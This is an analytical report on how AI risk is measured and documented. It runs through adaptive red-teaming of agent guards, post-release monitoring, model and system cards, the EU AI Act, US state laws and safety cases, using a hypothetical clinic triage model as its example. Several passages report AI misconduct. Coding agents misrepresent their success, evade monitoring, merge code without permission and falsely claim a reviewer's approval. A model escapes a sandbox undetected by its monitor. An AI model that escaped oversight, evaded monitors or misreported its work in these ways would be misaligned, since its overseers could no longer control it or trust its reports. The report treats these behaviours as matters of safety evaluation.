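Some defences still help under adaptive testing. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents that load packaged instructions, known as skills, from elsewhere. After attackers adapted to the guard, it cut their success rate in the privacy category from 43.3% to 8.3%. In its hardest category, the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An average over all categories would have hidden this weakness, which a sensible attacker would target.

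An adaptive test gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable a system is, because a better attacker may exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls for testing against attackers with no artificial limit on computing power, and against human attackers as well. That standard is demanding for a clinic whose opponents are patients in a hurry. The effort a successful attack takes is a more practical measure. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the institute's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. However, the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. This is useful progress against casual misuse, but it helps less once somebody publishes a working method.

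For some requirements, a developer can replace measurement with proof. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with two kinds of protection. A boundary outside the model decides which actions are allowed, and the researchers proved that no text the model reads or writes can change that decision. A second defence, inside the model's own process, is meant to stop hidden instructions from affecting the answer, and the researchers could only measure it. It held in 87% of trials against a well-informed attacker, with an interval from 70% to 95%. Another type of attack failed in all 30 trials, but by the rule of three its true success rate could still be about 10%. The clinic could likewise use conventional software to control access to patients' files and measure only the model's resistance to trick phrases.

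### Whether monitoring can replace prediction

If tests before release predict use so poorly, a developer might reasonably put less effort into prediction and more into monitoring the system after release. The driverless-car record shows how good evidence from use can be. Monitoring also avoids several threats to external validity, because it observes the system with real users, new inputs and real opponents.

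Monitoring can find faults that no benchmark tests for. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. Some merged changes into a project's main code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If the sessions were classified correctly, a sample of that size gives a 2% rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. A developer can track such a rate from month to month and see whether an update lowers it.

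The clinic is also well placed to monitor its model. If nurses read every message by evening, they can count the urgent ones that the model ranked as routine. They learn within hours whether each message was urgent, and misses are common enough to count.

Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and one in ten million is seriously harmful, so there are ten harmful answers a day. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would find nine, among about 100,000 false alarms. If a person can check 500 alarms a day, the developer needs about 200 people to find those nine answers. The developer could set the monitor to flag fewer answers, but it would then miss more of the harmful ones.

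A count from monitoring is also a lower bound unless someone knows how much the monitor misses. AISI treats its own counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds, after checking its monitor against examples people had identified by hand. If a monitor catches 70% of such examples and the measured rate is 2%, the true rate may be nearer 2.9%. This correction assumes that unknown cases are as easy to detect as known ones, which is doubtful when an agent tries to avoid detection.

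*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by AISI researchers, concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. In one simulation, models tried to escape from a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made in the weakest environment, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The version tested had no safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still regards monitoring as useful, but its *Technical primer* (2026) says the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

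Failures can also take months to discover. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 records had missed a set of tests with internet access. It then ran an automatic filter over roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter selected, and found no other case as serious. These records came from the company's own tests, and a product's effects on customers are harder to trace. At the clinic, a patient's message about a mild cough might describe an early sign of cancer. If the model calls it routine and the nurse agrees, nobody may discover the mistake until the patient is diagnosed a year later, when the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

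Monitoring can prevent harm if it blocks an action before the action takes effect. Otherwise, it can only help prevent the next case, which is of little use if the harm from the first is irreversible. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't withdraw them from everyone who has copied them, and may never learn how people use them.

A staged release is a sensible compromise. The clinic could start with one branch and expand only after several weeks of acceptable results, so that a new fault reaches fewer patients. A staged release limits the number of failures but not the harm a single failure can do. If one use of a system could cause a catastrophe, its developer still has to predict from tests whether it will, or restrict what the system can do.

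## What AI documentation records and what it leaves out

The clinic rents a language model that it did not train. Until it runs its own tests, it knows about the model only from the supplier's documents. Four types of document are now common, and each describes something different.

A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, inspired by the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer a fixed list of questions, such as why they collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled them, and which uses they advise against. A datasheet for the clinic's old messages might record that they all came from one branch and that the nurses disagreed about some of the labels.

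A model card is a short document that describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. They wanted each card to list the model's intended uses and break down its test results by groups of people and conditions of use, so that readers could see bad results for some groups even when the average was good.

A supplier's factsheet describes an AI service, which may contain several models. IBM researchers proposed these factsheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard.

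A system card describes a whole AI product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, not from the model alone. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how, for example, Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card" for long technical reports on new models.

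All four forms began as voluntary accounts that suppliers write about their own work, mainly to help others decide whether and how to use it. An airborne-software file exists so that a reviewer can check each requirement. Holding the model card to that standard is a little unfair to its inventors, but NIST's remark prompts the comparison.

### What the audits counted

Nearly every popular model now has a model card, but many cards are short. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) examined the 1,000 most popular of about 944,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but seven had a card, though only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words of description.

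In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the same site in January 2026. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, but usually not its training data or code. Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card, 425 had an explicit licence, 376 had fields on safety and 106 had a policy on acceptable use.

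Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for safety terms from NIST's profile on generative AI. Terms about information security appeared for 288 models and terms about harmful bias for 183. A keyword search doesn't distinguish warnings from test results, so these counts probably make the cards look more thorough than they are. Many safety sections contained only a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested the model. Popular models were no better documented by this measure, since downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related terms.

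Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded how deeply 100 Hugging Face model cards covered 11 topics. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, the metrics its developers used and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety tests and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially. About 20% covered interpretability, the only one of these topics below 50%, although Mamirov and colleagues write that safety-critical topics often fall below that level. The documents they reviewed were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

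They then scored 50 models automatically. For each item on a weighted list, a program searched for public documents, and three language models voted on whether the documents covered the item in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Documentation of tests for deceptive behaviour was worth up to 4 points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points, or 74%. The losses were 62% for tests of hallucination (inventing facts) and 58% for tests of child safety. The exercise cost less than $3, which makes it easy to repeat, but voting can't correct a mistake that all three language models make.

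*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about a leading model. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the new edition changed some questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. According to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, seven companies submitted reports on their own models. The index team wrote the other six, including the one on Anthropic.

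Mamirov and colleagues give xAI about 80%, while the index gives it 14 out of 100. Both scores may be right. The index assessed an older model, Grok 3, while the documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed include those for Grok 4.1. Their list also gives 45% of its weight to critical risks and safety tests, the main subjects of the Grok 4.1 documents. A transparency score can therefore have the same problem with construct validity as a safety score. These audits also check whether information is present, not whether it is accurate, so a detailed but false account could score well.

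### A system card beside an airborne-software file

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, exemplifies the most detailed current practice. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents from five leading developers and found that Anthropic's, for an earlier Claude model, had the most detailed system-level reporting. The Mythos 5.2 card also covers Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model but stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and is available to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

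The table compares the card and its related documents with the records that DO-178C requires.

| Record | Airborne-software file | Mythos 5.2 card and related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Specific statements, based on an analysis of hazards | Risk thresholds in Anthropic's policy, and broad rules of conduct in a published "constitution" |
| Links to design | From each requirement to the code, and back | A summary of training; nobody can link a rule to particular parameters |
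| Test results and pass criteria | A result for each requirement, with the expected outcome set in advance | Many results, but no stated score that would have crossed the next biology threshold |
| Known problems | A report on each fault and what the team did about it | Frank descriptions of weaknesses |
| Version control | A version number for every item, and a recorded procedure for changes | Dated cards, at least one with a list of corrections; one outside review covers an early version of the model |
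| Independent review | Checks by someone other than the author; the regulator can demand any record | Tests by outside organisations, one of which let Anthropic edit its summary |

Claude's constitution requires it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This works as a requirement because testers can check it. But the card doesn't estimate how awareness of being tested changes behaviour, and cheema objects that the card's wording on the subject is confusing and that Anthropic left out some of the results. The documentation includes a good deal of related data, but no result that settles whether the model follows the rule.

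The biology tests produce many results but have no pass mark. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. Some worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold.

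Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. If 3 out of 10 is acceptable, a reader may wonder whether 5 is too. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's separate verdict that the model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, citing an outside estimate that AI already speeds up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. An airborne-software file records the expected result before the test, so two reviewers who accept the same test result should have little to argue about.

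The card describes known problems better. For example, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes cites literature that is only superficially relevant and overestimates how new a minor variation is. This helps scientists who use the model, but it describes a tendency rather than a fault that an engineer can locate, repair and retest. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose identifiers for AI safety hazards, like those security researchers give software flaws, so that suppliers can state clearly which hazards they have fixed.

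Anthropic has adopted one common version-control practice from software, the changelog. Its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and includes a list of changes dated 11 June. Anthropic corrected mislabelled charts and the effort setting it had given for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. It also noted that it had changed how some safeguards behave.

Test results can come from a different version of the model than the one released. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, studied how far Mythos 5.2 could speed up AI research. Its observations are of an early snapshot and date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. An aviation reviewer would want to know what changed between the snapshot and the release, and how much of the testing the developer repeated.

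METR worked without pay and drafted its own summary for the card, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge about trends and earlier models. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests itself. METR (2026) stated that its review of Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

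METR is still more independent than the many FAA reviewers who work for the manufacturer. But an aviation authority can withhold approval until it sees the records it needs, while METR depends on what Anthropic agrees to share.

### Facts kept back and facts nobody has

AI documents omit some facts because the developer chose not to publish them, and others because nobody knows them. One way to tell which is to ask whether the developer could supply the missing fact immediately if required to.

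| Missing fact | Does the developer know it? | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the training data | Largely | Publication |
| Number of parameters and computing power used | Yes | Publication |
| What the developer changed in a new version | Yes | Publication |
| How much awareness of a test changes behaviour | Perhaps in part | Paired experiments, then publication |
| Failure rate in a new customer's use | No | A trial with that customer |
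| Remaining probability of catastrophic harm | No | Methods that do not exist yet |

The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. A developer knows that it retrained a model on new data, for instance, but may not know every way this changed the model's behaviour.

Developers often leave facts undisclosed about even the most heavily documented models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the June release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 as undisclosed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, on GPT-5.2, describes the training data in general terms that would fit many other models: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

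Developers describe the probability of serious harm in words. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the risk as low rather than very low. Readers can tell that Anthropic considers the risk higher than "very low", but not whether "low" means twice as much risk or a hundred times as much.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report supports this conclusion with four weaker claims, two that such misalignment is unlikely and two that it is somewhat unlikely. Together they can justify the stronger conclusion only if they are reasonably independent. If a well-hidden fault would escape Anthropic's tests of both earlier and current models, the tests of current models add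 little to the evidence from the earlier ones.

A further claim is that safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment. Phrases like these cover a wide range unless numbers go with them. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 80%, while another takes them to mean 10% and 50%. The probability that such misalignment exists and that safeguards would fail to mitigate the harm is then:

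first reader: 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2%

second reader: 0.10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5%

The second reader's figure is 25 times the first, although both have read the same words.

Anthropic removed some passages from the published report, so an outsider can't always tell whether a number is secret or does not exist. The limitations that Anthropic lists suggest that no number exists for the main question, because more disclosure would not resolve them. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

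### Whether commercial incentives explain the gaps

A sceptic might say that companies leave details out of their documentation because rivals, critics and lawyers would use them, and that better metrics would not change this.

The audits give considerable support to the sceptic's view that weak measurement is not the main cause of the gaps in AI documentation. If it were, companies with access to the same methods would leave similar gaps, but scores on the transparency index run from 14 to 95. IBM's score shows that a developer can answer nearly all of the questions. When the index team asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. They must have already had that information or been able to obtain it.

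Disclosure also varies with a company's business model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that four companies that sell to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for "upstream" disclosures, which cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. This may be because business customers ask for such facts before they sign a contract, but one or two of the four companies could account for much of the difference.

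The index's researchers suggest that incentives are part of the cause, since major companies try to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* puts more emphasis on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency than on industry-wide incentives. Mamirov and colleagues add that documentation takes time, that the engineers, safety teams and communications staff who must contribute often work separately, and that there is no agreed standard for the result.

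An experiment by Toma and colleagues helps to distinguish documentation gaps caused by a lack of effort from those caused by a lack of knowledge. They had a language model write model cards for 48 models from existing material, such as research papers and configuration files. Twenty-six cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The generated text was less similar to the original text in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. These results suggest that someone could write much of an ordinary model card by collecting known facts. However, the 48 models had unusually full documentation, so the results may be worse for models whose developers wrote little down.

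The sceptic's explanation is much weaker for the facts that matter most to risk. IBM could score 95 because the index mostly covers things a company can find out about its own work, so the score is not evidence that IBM knows how likely its model is to cause serious harm. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model's parameters and run the model as often as they like without the developer's permission. But outsiders still can't say how often it will fail in a particular clinic, or what the most effective attack on it would be, without solving the same measurement problems as the developer.

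Commercial incentives can also favour disclosure. A company that could demonstrate a failure rate as low as aviation's, one per billion hours, would have a strong selling point, even if its lawyers worried about putting the figure in writing.

Secrecy and weak measurement make each other worse. Test scores are harder to trust when developers don't disclose their training data, and developers gain little by paying for good safety tests if buyers can't tell them from poor ones.

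The four-step argument from NIST's remarks is therefore incomplete. Premise 3, that methods for measuring risk and trustworthiness are weak, explains why a system card can't give a credible probability of catastrophe, but not why it omits the number of parameters. Many of the gaps that auditors count are like the missing parameter number, and publishing the information would be enough to close them.

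### What the next company inherits

Suppose the clinic replaces its rented model with a message sorter from a small firm. The firm made the sorter by further training an open-weight model on practice messages that another language model wrote. The clinic asks whether any of its test messages could have been in the training data. The firm knows what data it used itself, but it knows only what the developers of the other two models have published about theirs. A fact that a developer chose not to publish is now as hard for the clinic to obtain as one that nobody has measured.

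Many developers of open-weight models use the output of other models, for example as synthetic training data or in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another. They rarely disclose this in a standard form, which Chae and colleagues call a hidden heritage problem. A firm that builds on such a model can't tell whether its refusal behavior, or any of its faults, came from another model.

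The card for an adapted model can also repeat test results from the original model. Toma and colleagues note that such cards often extend the original card, and 55 of the 231 long English cards they collected were for models other than base models. A safety score in the original card is evidence about the original model only, because further training can change any of the parameters.

A model's documentation can leave out its developer's rules about use. Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba make up 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but their model cards and licences don't mention it, and most of the licences allow almost any use. A firm could break the policy without seeing it, although Chae and colleagues doubt that a policy outside the licence is enforceable.

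A firm that rents a hosted model also has to keep up with changes. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.2 refers readers to the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 for most of its approach to safety, so a customer has to read all three and work out which statements still apply.

Safeguards can also change a product without its users noticing. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out a passage in the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in which Anthropic disclosed that it had limited how well Claude would help with developing advanced language models, including their training infrastructure, in a way users could not detect. Anthropic changed these safeguards within two days of the release. A firm that tested Fable 5 for such work on the first day might have attributed a poor result to lack of ability, and its test record would soon have been out of date.

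Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. To judge the risk to patients, someone has to combine what the developer knows about the model with what the clinic knows about the system that uses it.

The clinic can ask for a contract that names every underlying model and its version and requires notice of any change. Its own regular tests will show whether the sorter starts to miss more emergencies after an update, whatever the suppliers disclose. If it does, the clinic will have to ask the small firm why, and the firm may have to ask a developer that has no obligation to answer.

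## Technical files required by law, and safety cases

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the suppliers of some AI systems to write a technical file that covers a fixed list of items. Safety engineers in older industries use a different document, the safety case, in which a company argues from evidence that its system is safe enough for a stated use. A technical file is complete once it covers every item on the list, but a safety case can run to thousands of pages and still fail if it doesn't convince a sceptical reviewer.

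### The list in the EU's AI Act

Suppose the clinic is in the EU and buys its message sorter from the small firm. The sorter would probably be a high-risk system under the Act, a category that includes AI for emergency triage, hiring and law enforcement. *Article 11* (European Commission website) would require the firm to write its technical file before selling the sorter and keep it up to date. The file must demonstrate that the sorter meets the Act's requirements and give the authorities enough information to check. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

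The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine points. The table applies some of them to the sorter.

| Required item | What the firm could supply | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, labelling and cleaning of the training data | A datasheet for its practice messages | What data went into the two models it built on |
| Test procedures and metrics, with signed and dated reports | Results on 1,000 messages | Whether another grader would give the same results |
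| Accuracy, overall and for specific groups | Miss rates by age and language | Miss rates at a clinic it has never seen |
| Changes during the system's life | A version history | Every way in which retraining changed the model's behaviour |
| A plan for checking performance after the sale | Monthly counts of missed messages | Misses that the nurses also overlook |

This is more than a typical model card contains. Judged by the aviation standard, the list covers test results and versions fairly well, but the firm doesn't have to link each requirement to the parts of the program that meet it. The firm must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, which is about as much as anyone could describe for a neural network.

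Point 4 requires the firm to describe the "appropriateness of the performance metrics". This is in effect a requirement for construct validity, but the annex doesn't say how to judge the description. The firm could write that accuracy is a common metric that customers understand. The value of the file therefore depends on which official reads it. An official who only checked that every item was present would accept this description, even though a system with high accuracy can still miss emergencies, while one who took the word "demonstrate" seriously could refuse it.

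The technical file is for the authorities and, where the Act requires an outside assessment, for the assessors, not for the clinic's manager. The clinic gets instructions for use, in which the firm must state the sorter's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

### Accuracy that has to be "appropriate"

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no numbers, which is sensible because a miss rate that is fine for a spam filter could be terrible for triage. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. The legislators thus required a level of performance while recognising that the methods for measuring it needed work, much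 as NIST had written the year before the Act became law.

The European Commission's *Recital 74*, which explains the article's purpose, refers to EU law on measuring instruments. But unlike a shop's scale, the sorter has no agreed standard to be checked against.

The article's terms are also hard to translate into tests. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared them with machine learning research to help connect legal and technical vocabulary. The Act, for instance, treats accidental errors and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors. A firm could always run another test or add another safeguard, and the phrase gives no obvious point at which it has done enough.

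Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, turns parts of the article into yes/no checklist items, such as whether the accuracy, error rates and limits are on record. A sorter that missed 30% of emergencies could pass that item if its maker had written the figure down. The item is still useful, because an official who sees the figure can ask whether that error rate is appropriate.

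### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, are behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

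CEN and CENELEC then shortened the procedure for developing standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip its final vote if the earlier round of comments goes well, and that comments from that round will be held for the next version. A company could therefore comply with a standard that still has known faults.

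The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC announced that it "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's legal effect from 14 October, after the European Commission had cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes citation as a substantive review of whether a standard reflects the law. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises development, record-keeping and control over a system's life, so a firm can follow it closely and still not know how often its model fails.

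Standards closer to measurement are less advanced. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026, as did drafts on logging and cybersecurity. The logging draft came about 15 months after the due date in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1*, and the cybersecurity draft about 8 months after the date in its entry *prEN 18282*. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of Germany's standards body, gives a starting date of 4 August 2026 for the accuracy standard, two days after the accuracy duties should have begun to apply under the original Act. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned text as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for no particular sector, so the standard is unlikely to specify an acceptable miss rate for the clinic.

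The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties themselves. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay include late standards and the late creation of national authorities.

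A system already on the market on those dates stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. This exemption is awkward for trained models. If the firm retrains its sorter on new messages, the sorter's behaviour may change while its architecture, inputs and purpose stay the same, so the firm would have an obvious reason to argue that the design had not changed.

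The delay is only weak evidence that AI is hard to measure. Standards bodies are slow in other fields too, because they work by consensus among many national members. The order of progress is stronger evidence, because the standard on how to run a company came first and the one on accuracy had barely begun. Separately, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) calls on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

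### What the code of practice asks of evaluations

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet asked for standards on these models by October 2026. Instead, it directs developers to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

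The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. It asks developers to make sure that their evaluations have three qualities:

- **Internal validity**: the result is sound for the setting of the test. Evidence for this includes a large enough sample, repeated runs, and test questions that were not in the training data.
- **External validity**: the result also holds outside the test.
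- **Reproducibility**: other people who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

Few official documents describe the weaknesses of AI tests so directly. Developers already know how to meet much of the demand for internal validity and reproducibility, since error bars and fixed settings take effort but no new methods. But developers can't guarantee external validity for a model that recognises tests, and the code can't supply a method for doing so. Construct validity is not among the three qualities, so a precise and reproducible test of the wrong concept could appear to satisfy all of them.

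The code also requires something close to a safety case. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer has to justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also decide who is responsible for judging the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. Separating ownership from assurance means that the manager who wants to release a model isn't the only person who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

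### Published frameworks and audits in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have laws for the largest developers of advanced models. The Paypers, a trade publication, compares all three in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster analyses the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
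|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Notable duties | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. California requires a company to follow the framework it has published. The state's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no numerical threshold for probability. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, so two companies could comply fully and still publish results that nobody can compare.

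An independent audit can reduce the problem of trust, because the auditor may see records that the public does not. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. It is harder to establish whether those tests measure the danger, and auditors have no better methods for this than the company does. Audits also depend on the auditors' competence, and the accreditation of AI evaluators is still at an early stage.

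### A small safety case for the message sorter

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the sorter misses at most 2% of urgent messages". Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a claim.

Suppose the clinic's main claim is that version 4 of the sorter is safe enough to order one branch's messages on weekdays for the next six months. The clinic defines "safe enough" as ranking no more than 2% of urgent messages as routine in any age group, with a nurse reading every message by evening. For a month, the sorter ranked live messages while nurses kept sorting them by hand. The nurses judged 3,000 of the 60,000 messages urgent, and the sorter ranked 36 of those 3,000 (1.2%) as routine.

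| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic knows the main ways a wrong rank can hurt a patient | A workshop with nurses, and two years of complaints | A kind of message that nobody thought of |
| The sorter misses at most 2% of urgent messages in any age group | 36 misses in 3,000 | Wrong labels, or a winter with different illnesses |
| A nurse reads every message by evening and notices the missed ones | Time stamps from the month's trial | Nurses skim messages that the sorter has marked as routine |
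| The evidence still applies to the version in use | A contract that fixes the version, and a monthly reference test | An unannounced change to the software around the model |

The argument is that if misses are rare, and a nurse notices the missed messages the same day, the worst likely result is a delay of some hours for a few patients. With 150 urgent messages a day, a 2% miss rate would mean three such patients a day, a number the clinic also has to defend. It could point out that nurses used to read messages in order of arrival, so many urgent ones waited for hours. A reviewer might accept that comparison or ask why the clinic doesn't hire another nurse.

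The reviewer then looks at the age groups. Only 100 of the urgent messages concerned children under five, and the sorter missed three of them. The true miss rate for this group could be from 0.6% to 8.5% at 95% confidence, so the second claim has failed. The clinic could collect data for another year, or it could remove this group from the main claim and send every message about a child under five straight to a nurse. A conventional program can apply this rule by checking the date of birth, and an engineer can verify it by reading the code, with almost no statistics.

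The firm's technical file for the same sorter might contain the same figures, since Annex IV requires the file to report accuracy for specific groups. An official could tick that item and go to the next one. But in the safety case, three misses in 100 contradict a claim that the conclusion depends on, so the clinic has to respond.

The time stamps are also poor evidence because they show when a nurse opened each message but not whether the nurse read it carefully. During the trial, nurses sorted the messages without relying on the sorter, so the trial can't show how attentive they will be once the sorter has marked most messages as routine. The clinic could test this by adding a few invented emergencies to the routine queue and counting how many the nurses notice.

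### Where safety cases come from

Britain developed this approach mostly in response to disasters. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, it began to license nuclear sites and required operators to justify the safety of their plants. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 that the existing rules focused too much on individual pieces of equipment, and recommended that each operator show that its whole platform was safe. Parliament made offshore safety cases compulsory in 1992. Safety cases then spread to railways and military equipment, and engineers developed diagrams that link claims to evidence.

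A goal of this kind suits new technology because the regulator doesn't have to know which design a company will choose. But it shifts work onto the regulator, who has to understand an unfamiliar argument each time. A list is quicker to check and treats companies more equally.

Driverless vehicles were an obvious candidate for safety cases, since nobody knew how to write detailed rules for them. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its trained models, sensors and maintenance. The standard has long lists of topics that the safety case must cover, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. It therefore combines features of a technical file and a safety case. The lists make omissions less likely, and the company still has to argue that what it did was enough.

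UL 4600 also ties claims to measurements taken after release. A "safety performance indicator" is a metric with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose a company claims that its cars detect pedestrians at night in time to stop. If road records show more late detections than the threshold allows, the claim is false, even if no one has been hurt, and the company must correct the car or the argument. This is a good use of monitoring because it can reveal a faulty assumption before it leads to an accident. The clinic could use its monthly reference test in the same way.

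### Proposals for frontier AI

Several groups have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into types. One is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, and another is that it could but is trustworthy enough not to.

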